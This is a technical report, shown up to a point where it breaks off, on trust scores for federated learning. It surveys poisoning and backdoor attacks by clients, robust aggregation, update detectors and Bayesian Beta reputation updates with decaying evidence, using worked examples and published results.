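# Trust scores for federated learning clients: Bayesian evidence that decays over training rounds

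## Federated training, harmful clients and the purpose of a trust score

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a server only an update, the change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list Google's Gboard phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the early uses of federated learning.

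The server has no access to the training data, so it cannot check directly whether an update comes from honest work. It can instead keep a trust score for each client, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates from the client's past rounds how likely its next update is to be good. The server uses this score to decide how much weight to give that update. Many papers call this score reputation.

### One round of federated averaging

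A round begins when the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current parameters, $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples and returns its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between its trained parameters and $w_t$. The server then adds a weighted sum of the updates to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold, so a client with twice the data has twice the influence. This method, called federated averaging, is still the most widely used way to combine updates, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers.

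The weakness shows up in a small example with one parameter and five clients who hold equal amounts of data. Honest training would produce the updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. If the fifth client sends −18.8 instead of 1.2, the average becomes (3.8 − 18.8)/5 = −3, and the parameter moves three units in the wrong direction even though four of the five clients were honest. The fifth client can produce any average $U$ by sending $5U - 3.8$. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if the server combines updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector.

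### What harmful clients do

Many harmful updates are accidental. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, mention crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels. Researchers call a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, if it may send any update at all, whether through fault or malice. This model is deliberately pessimistic, so a defence that works against such clients also works in milder cases.

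A malicious client can corrupt its training data or the update it sends. In label flipping, the client trains normally but on wrong labels. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client that relabels every "apple" as "banana", so that the shared model learns the same mistake. A client can also skip training and write the update itself, which gives it more freedom.

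A backdoor is a narrower attack that changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Avent and colleagues describe a model that classifies green cars as birds and works properly on everything else. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a server that monitors only that measure will miss the backdoor. Avent and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors.

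### Limiting the damage within one round

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops a fixed fraction at both ends and averages the rest. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. In the example above, the median of −18.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is 0.9, and a mean that drops one value at each end is also 0.9. Both are much closer to the four positive values than the plain average of −3 is.

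Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-Credit*, measured the difference with ten clients and 100 rounds on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their hostile clients sent parameters with the sign reversed. The clients' datasets differed in distribution, a condition known as non-IID data (not independent and identically distributed). The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Hostile clients out of ten | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
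|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.43 | 95.52 | 96.12 |
| 1 | 67.26 | 95.02 | 95.26 |
| 2 | 52.29 | 95.84 | 64.41 |
| 3 | 21.08 | 94.78 | 27.18 |

The median remains robust throughout, but the trimmed mean fails when a second attacker is added, as expected if it cut only one value from each end.

Sign reversal is a crude attack, though. When four of the ten clients flipped labels on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, Chen and colleagues found that the median's accuracy fell from 67.84% to 49.45%, only slightly above the plain average's 47.88%. A plausible reason is that a client training on wrong labels still produces an update of ordinary size and shape, and with four such clients the middle value is no longer reliable.

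Robust rules also have a drawback when nobody attacks. Non-IID data makes honest updates differ, so a rule that discards outliers will discard some honest updates. With no hostile client present, Krum reached 85.30% on the non-IID digits, compared with 96.43% for the plain average.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports a more severe failure on an unbalanced version of MNIST, in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Every client was again honest, and this time they all drew from the same distribution. Models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common of the ten classes.

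### What a rule without memory discards

In the five-client example, the median limited the damage, but the result was still 0.9 instead of the honest median of 1.0. The fifth client could have had the same effect by sending 0.8, which could not fairly be called an outlier because an honest client also sent it. A shift this small hardly matters in a single round. If the fifth client pulls the same way in every round, though, the shifts add up, while the random errors of honest clients tend to cancel.

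Karimireddy and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They call a method permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when someone shuffles the clients' names in every round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property, because they use only the current round's updates and ignore who sent them. For any such method there are simple training problems on which the expected error stays at or above a level of order

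$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of hostile clients, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. More rounds of training do not bring the error below that level. The result is a worst case, but the same authors also ran an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, and every robust rule they tried lost a good deal of accuracy.

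Client names let the server combine evidence across rounds. Suppose the server runs a detector, a test that flags suspicious updates, and it flags an honest client in one round out of five and a hostile client in two out of five. One flag is weak evidence, since honest clients are often flagged too. Over fifty rounds, though, the honest client should collect about 10 flags and the hostile one about 20, with chance variation of roughly 3 either way if rounds are independent, so the two become fairly easy to tell apart. A memoryless rule cannot use this history, so if two clients send the same update today, it treats one with fifty slightly suspicious rounds behind it the same as one with a single such round.

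Defences can also use past rounds without a trust score. Karimireddy and colleagues use momentum, where each client sends a running average of its gradients. Averaging reduces the noise in honest clients' updates, so a robust aggregation rule can detect a client that pushes the model in the same direction every round. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) uses a simpler method, a counter for each client. The server sets the counter to a fixed value $M$ whenever it flags the client, lowers it by one in each clean round, and reduces the client's weight until the counter reaches zero. This handles clients that alternate between good and bad rounds. But the counter records only how recent the last flag was, so it is $M$ after one flag or after fifty in a row.

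### What a trust score adds and what it needs

A trust score reflects both how much evidence there is about a client and how recent it is. It also allows a graded response to a client that is doubtful but not clearly hostile. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) criticises many existing defences for judging each round independently and then either fully including a client or excluding it. Under such a scheme, a client with a brief network fault can be permanently excluded, and an attacker that behaves well for several rounds is accepted.

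More rounds average out chance, but not a lasting difference between clients. If a hospital treats an unusual population and the detector therefore flags its updates in two rounds out of five, its record will match that of the hostile client above, and fifty rounds will only make the server more confident in the wrong conclusion. A trust score depends on a detector that can separate unusual updates from harmful ones at least some of the time.

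A trust score also depends on clients having persistent identities, because a client that can return under a new name can escape its record. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of clients may turn hostile in every round, their lower bound applies to all algorithms, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance. Clients must also participate more than once, because a single observation does not provide a history.

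The third condition is that the server can see individual updates, which conflicts with some of the privacy that federated learning offers. McMahan and colleagues noted that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, goes further by revealing only the sum of the updates. A server that scores clients in the ordinary way can use neither method.

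### Known institutions and anonymous phones

Whether these conditions hold depends mostly on who the clients are. In cross-silo training they are organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually no more than a hundred. Avent and colleagues describe them as almost always available, with names that let the server address each one. If twenty hospitals take part in all 200 rounds, the server gets 200 observations of each.

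Cross-device training uses phones and other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical sizes of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices in a round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. With 1,000 phones a round, 2,000 rounds and a population of 100 million, the average phone appears 0.02 times. With a million devices and 10,000 rounds of 5,000, each would appear about 50 times on average, so a server could in principle build a history for each device. But the usual design for phones has no client identifiers to link a device's appearances, and it assumes that a device takes part once.

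*FedFOR* (2022) states that algorithms that carry information about a client from round to round largely reduce to plain federated averaging in this setting. Averaging weighted by trust scores would do the same, because nearly every client would still have its starting score.

A per-client history is therefore realistic for known institutions and mostly unrealistic for anonymous phones. The network that Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) built in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* falls in between. It has no central server, and every machine holds a cryptographic key as its identity. Of its 1,000 machines, 200 did the training, and the busiest of them took part in 56 of 100 rounds.

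The institutional setting is also where a single client can do the most harm. One bad hospital among ten has a large share of every average, whereas one bad phone among millions is usually insignificant. The hospital also has many rounds in which to earn a good score before it attacks.

### The loop and the meaning of λ

Most trust schemes repeat four steps: observe, update, discount and act. The system of Jia and colleagues includes all four.

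- **Observe.** At least three other machines test whether a client's update improves accuracy on public images, and a majority vote turns the result into a 1 or a 0.
- **Update.** The outcome goes into one of two running counts, good or bad. The counts set a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability.
- **Discount.** Both old counts shrink by a factor of 0.95 before the new outcome goes in, so that recent rounds weigh more.
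- **Act.** The score $r_k$ is the good count divided by the sum of both, and the client's weight in the average changes from $n_k/n$ to $n_k r_k / \sum_j n_j r_j$.

In the five-client example, suppose the honest clients have scores of 0.9 and the hostile one has 0.3. The hostile client's weight falls from 20% to about 8%, and its update of −18.8 now pulls the average down to about −0.57 instead of −3. The parameter still moves the wrong way. Blanchard and colleagues' result applies to any non-zero weights, so a low score alone does not limit the effect of an extreme update. A trust score therefore works best alongside a limit on how much one client can change the model in one round.

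Papers use "decay factor" in opposite senses when describing the discounting step. Here λ means the share of old evidence kept at each step, so old evidence loses weight faster when λ is smaller. Jia and colleagues use the term this way. With λ = 0.95, an observation keeps about 60% of its weight after ten rounds. Chen and colleagues also call their parameter β a decay factor, but a larger β gives the past less weight. If their update is an ordinary moving average, their β = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.9.

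*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) has two such parameters. One is a weight of 0.20 on new evidence, which corresponds to λ = 0.8. The other is also called λ, but it is a decay rate of 0.02, which multiplies a client's trust score by exp(−0.02), or about 0.98, in each round the client misses. Using 0.02 as λ in Jia and colleagues' formula would instead erase 98% of a client's record in every round.

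## Turning each client update into evidence

Before a server can keep a record of a client, a detector has to turn each update into either a yes/no outcome or a grade. Detectors differ mainly in what they compare the update with: an update the server trusts, the other clients' updates, or the model's performance on data the server holds. Some schemes have no separate test and record whether a robust aggregation rule kept the update.

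### Comparing an update with a trusted reference

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as if it were a client. This produces a reference update $g_0$. An update $g_i$ from client $i$ then gets the grade

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

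The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average of the results weighted by the grades.

For example, if a model has two parameters and the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5, an update of (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. An update of (40, 30) gets the same grade, but rescaling shrinks it to (4, 3), so its larger size gives it no extra influence. An update of (−3, −4) gets a grade of zero and has no effect.

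The method needs both the clipping at zero and the rescaling. On non-IID handwritten digits, with 20 hostile clients out of 100, the full method kept the error rate at 6% or below under every attack that Cao and colleagues tried. Label flipping raised the error to 90% when the clipping was removed, and an attack that greatly enlarges its updates raised it to 94% when the rescaling was removed.

Each round requires only one small training run and one inner product per client. The clean dataset is harder to obtain, because it has to resemble the clients' combined data reasonably well. Google had employees type on Gboard to create one. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) points out that this is harder for hospitals, because the records needed for the dataset cannot leave the institutions that hold them.

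Cao and colleagues call their grade a trust score, but the server recomputes it every round and keeps no history. In this report, the grade counts as evidence that a trust score could accumulate over rounds.

A server without clean data can use the aggregate of all the updates as its reference. But hostile clients help form the aggregate, and honest clients with unusual data send updates that point away from it. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, ran this test as a baseline with 15 clients, seven of which trained on wrong labels. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are hostile with the share of hostile clients that are flagged, and equals 1 when both shares are 1. On CIFAR-10, the baseline scored 1.00 when all clients had similar data and 0.38 when they did not.

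### Comparing clients with one another

Krum's score is the standard example of a distance test. If the server expects at most $b$ hostile clients among $n$, the score of client $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_j - g_i\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-b-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. A low score means that the update has close neighbours. To make a grade of such distances, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, subtract the median score, divide by the typical deviation from that median, and map the result to a number between 0 and 1. A client exactly at the median gets 0.5.

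The server needs no data for this test, but it must compare every pair of clients, which means computing 190 distances for 20 clients and 19,900 for 200. In Bouchiha and Blanc's timings, Multi-Krum, the version of Krum that keeps several updates, took 0.23 seconds with 20 clients and 8.6 seconds with 200. The test also needs enough honest clients, because a large group of attackers sending similar updates would be one another's nearest neighbours.

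Abed and colleagues use a version that needs less computation, for networks without a central server. A small committee compares each update with the few it already holds, using the lengths of four layers and one cosine. It needs both kinds of measurement because reversing an update's sign changes the cosine but none of the lengths, while adding random noise mainly increases the lengths. They report that validation took 92% less time than in a scheme that retrains every model it evaluates. But honest institutions with skewed data also fail such tests, so in their design a statistical anomaly leads only to a temporary suspension.

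### Measuring the effect on held-out data

The most direct test applies the update and measures what happens to the model. If $L$ is the loss on data that the server holds, the evidence for client $i$ is

$$\theta_i = L(w_t) - L(w_t + \Delta_i)$$

A positive value means the update improved the model. Jia and colleagues use a test of this kind, a majority vote on public images, which measures accuracy instead of loss.

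*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called BANT to turn these differences into weights. The server sets negative values to zero and divides each remaining value by their sum. Suppose the current loss is 0.80 and five clients' updates would change it to 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79 and 1.10. With the negative value set to zero, the improvements are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so the clients' shares for the round are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The fourth client's update would also reduce the loss, but its share is only a quarter of the first client's.

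An honest update can also raise the loss by chance, because each client trains on random batches. BANT therefore averages the new share with the client's previous weight:

$$\omega_i^t = (1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{\max(0,\theta_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,\theta_j)}$$

Here β is the weight on new evidence, so λ is 1 − β. This memory protects an honest client after a bad round, but it also protects an attacker, as Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge. With β = 0.1, a client with a weight of 0.2 that sends a harmful update still has a weight of 0.18 afterwards. BANT therefore also excludes any update that fails to reduce the loss from the current round, whatever its sender's weight.

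BANT did well in a test on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 records from a public dataset as the held-out data. Four of the hospitals sent the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.5. BANT's model detected atrial fibrillation with an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.83 without an attack, while FLTrust's model fell to 0.13. Molodtsov and colleagues say that FLTrust relies on an honest majority, but this is hard to reconcile with its original results, in which Cao and colleagues kept the error at 4% on IID digits with 60% of clients hostile. FLTrust might also have failed because its reference update matched the hospitals' data poorly.

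Held-out tests require one evaluation of the model per client. The added time can be modest when the dataset is small. In the same heart study, without an attack, a BANT round took about 12% longer than a round of undefended training, while an FLTrust round took 53% longer. Bouchiha and Blanc measured a much larger overhead for AutoDFL, which ranks clients by the effect of their updates on accuracy and loss. It took 17 seconds to process 20 clients and 97 seconds to process 200.

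These tests can also miss backdoors, which barely affect accuracy on clean data. On traffic-sign images, AutoDFL caught only 18% of the updates from one backdoor attack, even though the clients' data was IID. Multi-Krum, which compares distances between updates, caught 96%.

### Recording whether a robust rule kept the update

A server that already runs a robust aggregation rule can collect evidence with almost no extra computation by recording a 1 for each update the rule keeps and a 0 for each one it rejects. This works only for rules that select whole updates. A coordinate-wise median may take one parameter from one client and the next from another, so neither client's update is clearly kept or rejected.

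Many selection rules keep a fixed number of updates, which by itself produces some false positives. In Bouchiha and Blanc's tests, Multi-Krum kept 13 of 20 updates in every round and rejected the other seven. When no client was hostile, all seven rejections fell on honest clients, giving a false-positive rate of 7/20, or 0.35, which matches the measured rate. When six clients attacked from the first round and the rule caught nearly all of them, about one rejection per round fell on the 14 honest clients, a rate of 1/14, or 0.07, which also matches the measurement. Honest clients therefore build up worse records when there is no attack than during one, and a server that counts every rejection as evidence of misbehavior will lower their trust scores without good reason.

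### Yes/no outcomes and grades

A yes/no outcome is easy to store and interpret. After 50 rounds, the server has a count of good rounds and a count of bad ones, from which it can calculate the share of rounds the client passed. However, an update just over the threshold counts the same as one far beyond it.

A grade keeps that difference, but its scale is often arbitrary. A cosine of 0.3 does not mean that the update has a 30% chance of being good, and a BANT share of 0.1 may belong to a perfectly harmless client that had helpful companions. Someone has to decide which grade counts as neutral, and this choice affects every later score. Bouchiha and Blanc combine the two forms:

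$$C_i = \alpha\,\hat{C}_i + (1-\alpha)\,K_i$$

Here $\hat{C}_i$ is the distance grade, $K_i$ is 1 if the filter kept the update and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much the grade counts.

### How detector errors limit a trust score

Suppose a yes/no detector flags a good update with probability $f$ (its false-positive rate) and a bad update with probability $p$ (its true-positive rate), independently in each round. Over many rounds, the share of good outcomes approaches $1-f$ for an honest client and $1-p$ for a client that attacks every time. These limits depend only on the detector's rates, so running more rounds does not change them.

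With $f = 0.1$ and $p = 0.7$, the honest client's share approaches 0.9 and the attacker's approaches 0.3. The two separate quickly. After ten rounds, the honest client should have about nine good outcomes and the attacker about three, with chance variation of roughly one either way. But the attacker's share never approaches zero, so if the server multiplies each client's weight by this share, the attacker keeps a third of an honest client's influence throughout training.

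For a client that attacks in a fraction $q$ of rounds, the long-run share is

$$1 - f - q\,(p-f)$$

The score's usable range is therefore $p-f$, which is 0.6 in this example. If $p$ equals $f$, the detector provides no information, no matter how many rounds it runs.

An honest client with unusual data, flagged in 40% of rounds like the hospital described earlier, has a long-run share of 0.6. A client that has ordinary data but attacks every second round has the same share, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

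Using a threshold leaves the problem of choosing its value. If the server blocks clients whose share falls below 0.5, the unusual client has about a 17% chance of being below it after ten rounds and about 6% after fifty, so it helps to wait more rounds before blocking. A threshold of 0.7 would almost surely block this client in the long run. A less sensitive detector would flag it less often but would also miss more attacks. An attacker can also lower $p$ by sending milder updates, so $p$ is not a fixed property of the detector.

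### Reputation simulated from measured error rates

Bouchiha and Blanc directly tested this link between error rates and reputation in crowdsourced training, which anyone may join. Their filter, R2-NNM, averages each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with better reputations. It then uses Multi-Krum to choose which updates to keep. A client's reputation rises when its updates agree with the filter's choice, so the server needs no held-out data.

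They measured $p$ and $f$ for R2-NNM and six other detectors in training runs with 20 clients, six of them hostile. They then simulated each client's reputation by drawing outcomes at these rates, so the filter kept an honest client's update with probability $1-f$ and a hostile client's with probability $1-p$. The results below are for FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and a backdoor attack called A3FL.

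| Detector and data | $p$ | $f$ | Honest reputation | Hostile reputation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-NNM, IID | 0.968 | 0.255 | 0.822 | 0.085 | 0.737 |
| R2-NNM, non-IID | 0.962 | 0.255 | 0.818 | 0.096 | 0.722 |
| AutoDFL, IID | 0.921 | 0.258 | 0.792 | 0.120 | 0.672 |
| AutoDFL, non-IID | 0.492 | 0.287 | 0.773 | 0.419 | 0.354 |
| DeepSight, non-IID | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.973 | 0.760 | 0.214 |

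Non-IID data hurt AutoDFL most. Its gap almost halved here and fell from 0.724 to 0.390 on CIFAR-10, while R2-NNM's gap barely changed, from 0.735 to 0.731. AutoDFL's gap shrank because it missed more attacks. On the clothing images, its true-positive rate fell by nearly half but its false-positive rate rose by only 0.03, so hostile clients gained reputation and honest ones lost little. The paper's text reports hostile reputations as high as 0.85 under AutoDFL, but the highest value in its table is 0.42.

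The results for DeepSight, a detector that groups similar updates, show a problem with the simulation. DeepSight flagged nobody, so honest and hostile clients had identical yes/no outcomes and should have ended with equal reputations, but the gap was still 0.214. That gap can only come from the graded part of the score, which must have favoured honest clients whatever the detector did. All the reported gaps lie within about 0.03 of $0.21 + 0.7\,(p-f)$, so a useless detector would still produce a gap of about 0.21. AutoDFL's gap of 0.354 is only about 0.14 above that level.

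The same problem affects the paper's comparison of yes/no and graded evidence, so it is still unknown how real grades would compare. R2-NNM's gap on non-IID traffic signs fell only from 0.724 to 0.711 as α rose from 0 to 1. This could mean that the choice hardly matters, or that the simulated grades had a built-in gap of about 0.71 and the yes/no outcomes happened to produce a similar one, in which case any mixture of the two would give nearly the same result.

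The low reputations of hostile clients also come from simulations in which those clients attack in every round. In the training runs, the backdoor attack was active only between rounds 60 and 80, so a client that behaved well until then would have started the attack with a good record.

Reputation reflected how good the detector was, but feeding it back into the filter did little to improve detection. On the non-IID clothing images, the same filter without reputation had a true-positive rate of 0.960 and a false-positive rate of 0.256, almost the same as R2-NNM's.

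### Blaming a whole round under secure aggregation

All of these tests need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Under secure aggregation, the server can evaluate only the combined result and must divide the credit or blame among the clients that took part.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) rewards or penalises all the clients that trained in a round together. In each round, the server picks nine clients, favouring those with higher reputations, and they report the current model's loss on their own data. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the previous round by 0.85. Otherwise, it multiplies those reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. The six clients with the highest losses then train the next update.

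In a test of the method with 12 clients, one client sent either random noise or reversed gradients. The attacker's reputation stayed around 0.05, while the honest clients' stayed at 0.85 or above. Accuracy with the method reached nearly 80%, about the same as without an attack, whereas plain averaging failed to recover.

Honest clients still take most of the penalties, because each spoiled round penalizes five of them along with the attacker. The attacker needs about 18 bad rounds in a row to fall from 1 to 0.05, and over those rounds the 11 honest clients would take 90 penalties, or about eight each. Their reputations recover because one good round more than cancels one bad round. On average, a client's reputation moves back toward 1 as long as fewer than about 53% of its rounds fail.

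That condition holds with a single attacker. If the server chose the six trainers at random and every round with an attacker failed, an honest client would share 5/11 (45%) of its rounds with the attacker. This is the method's effective false-positive rate, even though its test of the combined model makes no mistakes. The rate rises to 73% with two attackers and 88% with three. Honest clients' reputations would then also fall at first, and the gap between honest and hostile clients' failure rates would shrink from 55 percentage points with one attacker to 12 with three. Favouring clients with better reputations should gradually reduce how often honest clients train alongside attackers, but the experiments with one attacker do not test whether this happens fast enough.

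The method also assumes that clients report their losses truthfully. If the model's quality has not changed, one of the nine clients can trigger a false alarm by reporting a loss more than 3.25 times the true value. The server would then discard a good model and penalize the clients that trained it. Assumpcao and Villas tested corrupted updates but not false loss reports.

### Using overlapping groups to narrow the blame

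When the server sees only combined updates, smaller groups let it identify hostile clients more precisely. *FedGT* (2023) borrows from group testing, a method for finding a few bad items by testing mixtures rather than each item. The server places clients in overlapping groups, sees only each group's combined update, and uses the test results to infer which clients are probably hostile. Groups of one client would be ordinary federated learning, and one group of all clients would be full secure aggregation, so group size trades privacy against detection.

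Suppose five clients are tested in the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}, and the tests are perfect. If only {2, 4, 5} passes, clients 2, 4 and 5 are honest, so client 1 must have caused {1, 4, 5} to fail. Client 3 remains in doubt because its only group also contains client 1. It may be honest, but an attacker in its place would produce the same test results.

*Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020) instead scores clients by how the model changes from round to round. If a round improves the model more than the one before it, its clients gain a point and the previous round's clients lose one. If a round does not improve the model, its clients lose a point. Suppose round 7 adds 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and round 8 adds 0.9. A client that took part only in round 8 gains a point, one that took part only in round 7 loses a point, and one that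 took part in both has no net change. Improvements also vary by chance, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The method relies on clients being grouped with different clients over time.

Known institutions usually take part in every round, which leaves no differences in membership to compare. Xhemrishi and colleagues solved this by applying the point rules to overlapping groups within each round as well as between neighbouring rounds. They ran 20 rounds with 15 clients and a test dataset on the server. Hostile clients shifted every training label by one class. With five hostile clients, the average F1 scores over ten runs were:

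| Data | Points, all rounds | FedGT, all rounds | Cosine with aggregate | Points, best single round | FedGT, best single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Both private methods performed better on every dataset when they accumulated evidence over rounds than when they used even the best single round. The simple point rules also beat the cosine test on the non-IID data, although that test uses individual updates. This is probably because the points depend on measured accuracy, whereas the cosine test penalises clients for differing from the rest.

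FedGT's F1 score of 0.50 on non-IID CIFAR-10 is poor. A server would get the same score by flagging all 15 clients, which would catch all five attackers but make only a third of its flags correct. Some honest clients are still at risk of being flagged under the point system. A server that flags four attackers and one honest client has an F1 score of 0.8, close to the system's 0.84. With only one hostile client, the system's score averaged 0.72 on the same data and varied widely between runs.

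Repeated testing may also weaken the privacy that secure aggregation provides. Xhemrishi and colleagues designed the groups so that the server cannot isolate one client's model by combining the sums from a single round. But late in training, a client's model hardly changes between rounds, so the server may be able to isolate it by combining sums from different groups in neighbouring rounds. Keeping the same groups would avoid these new combinations, but in their experiments, testing the same groups repeatedly did not improve detection. They leave open how to design groups that protect privacy across rounds.

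## Updating a trust score with Bayes' rule

A detector labels each of a client's updates as good or bad. The simplest trust score is the share of updates labeled good, but this is undefined for a new client and jumps to 1 if the client's first update is labeled good. Bayes' rule solves both problems by combining the client's record with a prior distribution, which describes what the server assumes about the client before seeing any evidence.

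### The update rule

Let θ be the probability that a client's update passes the detector in a given round. If θ stays constant and rounds are independent, a particular record with $S$ good and $F$ bad rounds has probability $\theta^S(1-\theta)^F$. For the prior, the server uses a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ for two positive numbers $a$ and $b$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

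$$p(\theta \mid S, F) \propto \theta^S(1-\theta)^F \times \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1} = \theta^{a+S-1}(1-\theta)^{b+F-1}$$

The result, known as the posterior distribution, is Beta(a+S, b+F). The server therefore only has to add 1 to the first number after each good round and 1 to the second after each bad one. The trust score is the mean of this distribution:

$$r = \frac{a+S}{a+b+S+F}$$

The mean is also the probability that the client's next update passes, given its record so far.

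Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used this rule in *The Beta Reputation System*, which they designed for online marketplaces. In their example, the prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of θ as equally likely. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8. The density peaks at 7/8, the observed share of good outcomes, although they describe 0.8 as the most likely value. The mean is slightly lower than the peak because the prior has the same effect as adding one good outcome and one bad one.

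### Equal scores with unequal evidence

Suppose one client has passed in 1 round out of 2 and another in 100 out of 200. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, both have a score of 0.5, but the distributions behind the scores are very different:

| Record | Posterior | Score | Standard deviation | Chance that θ exceeds 0.6 | Score after one more good round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 35% | 0.600 |
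| 100 of 200 | Beta(101, 101) | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.2% | 0.502 |

The first client may well be a reliable one that had a bad round, but the second almost certainly is not. The score alone doesn't distinguish them, so the server should store both counts.

Jia and colleagues measure uncertainty as 1 divided by the sum of the two Beta parameters, which gives 0.25 for the first client here and 0.005 for the second. Their system excludes any machine with an uncertainty above 0.1 from sensitive operations, whatever its score. They describe this cutoff as fewer than 10 interactions, but a new machine needs 12 to qualify because the system multiplies old counts by 0.95 each round.

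### How the prior treats newcomers

A new client has no record, so its score is the prior mean $a/(a+b)$, which is 0.5 for a Beta(1, 1) prior. If the server multiplies weights by scores, the new client has 56% of the influence of an established client with the same amount of data and a score of 0.9.

The prior also determines how quickly the score moves. It helps to write $a = Wc$ and $b = W(1-c)$, where the base rate $c$ is the starting score and $W$ is the number of rounds of evidence that the prior is worth. The score then becomes

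$$r = \frac{S + Wc}{S + F + W}$$

Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) both start at 0.5, but $W$ is 2 for the first and 20 for the second. Ten good rounds raise the score to 0.92 with the first prior and only to 0.67 with the second. A heavy prior prevents a newcomer from gaining trust in a few rounds, but it also slows the server's response to a hostile one. If the detector flags good updates at rate $f$ and bad ones at rate $p$, the expected gap between an honest client and one that always attacks is

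$$(p-f)\,\frac{n}{n+W}$$

after $n$ rounds. Jia and colleagues prove a version of this formula for decaying counts. With $p-f = 0.6$, the gap after ten rounds is 0.5 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.2 for Beta(10, 10).

The base rate can differ from 0.5. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (2007), suggest calculating it from the combined record of existing members, and lowering it if the operator wants to make entry harder. Calculating it this way would suit a server whose detector often flags honest clients. If honest clients pass in only 65% of rounds, as they did under Multi-Krum when nobody attacked, an honest newcomer that starts at 0.9 will lose trust.

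A high starting score also lets clients gain trust by rejoining under a new name whenever their score has fallen below the starting value. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, starts every client at 1, so in an open system a client could erase any loss of trust by rejoining.

### Adaptive Federated Averaging

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) introduced Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), the first clear use of the Beta update in federated learning. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) proposed using reputation to choose which mobile devices take part in training.

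AFA combines a detector, a trust score and a blocking rule. In each round the server takes these steps:

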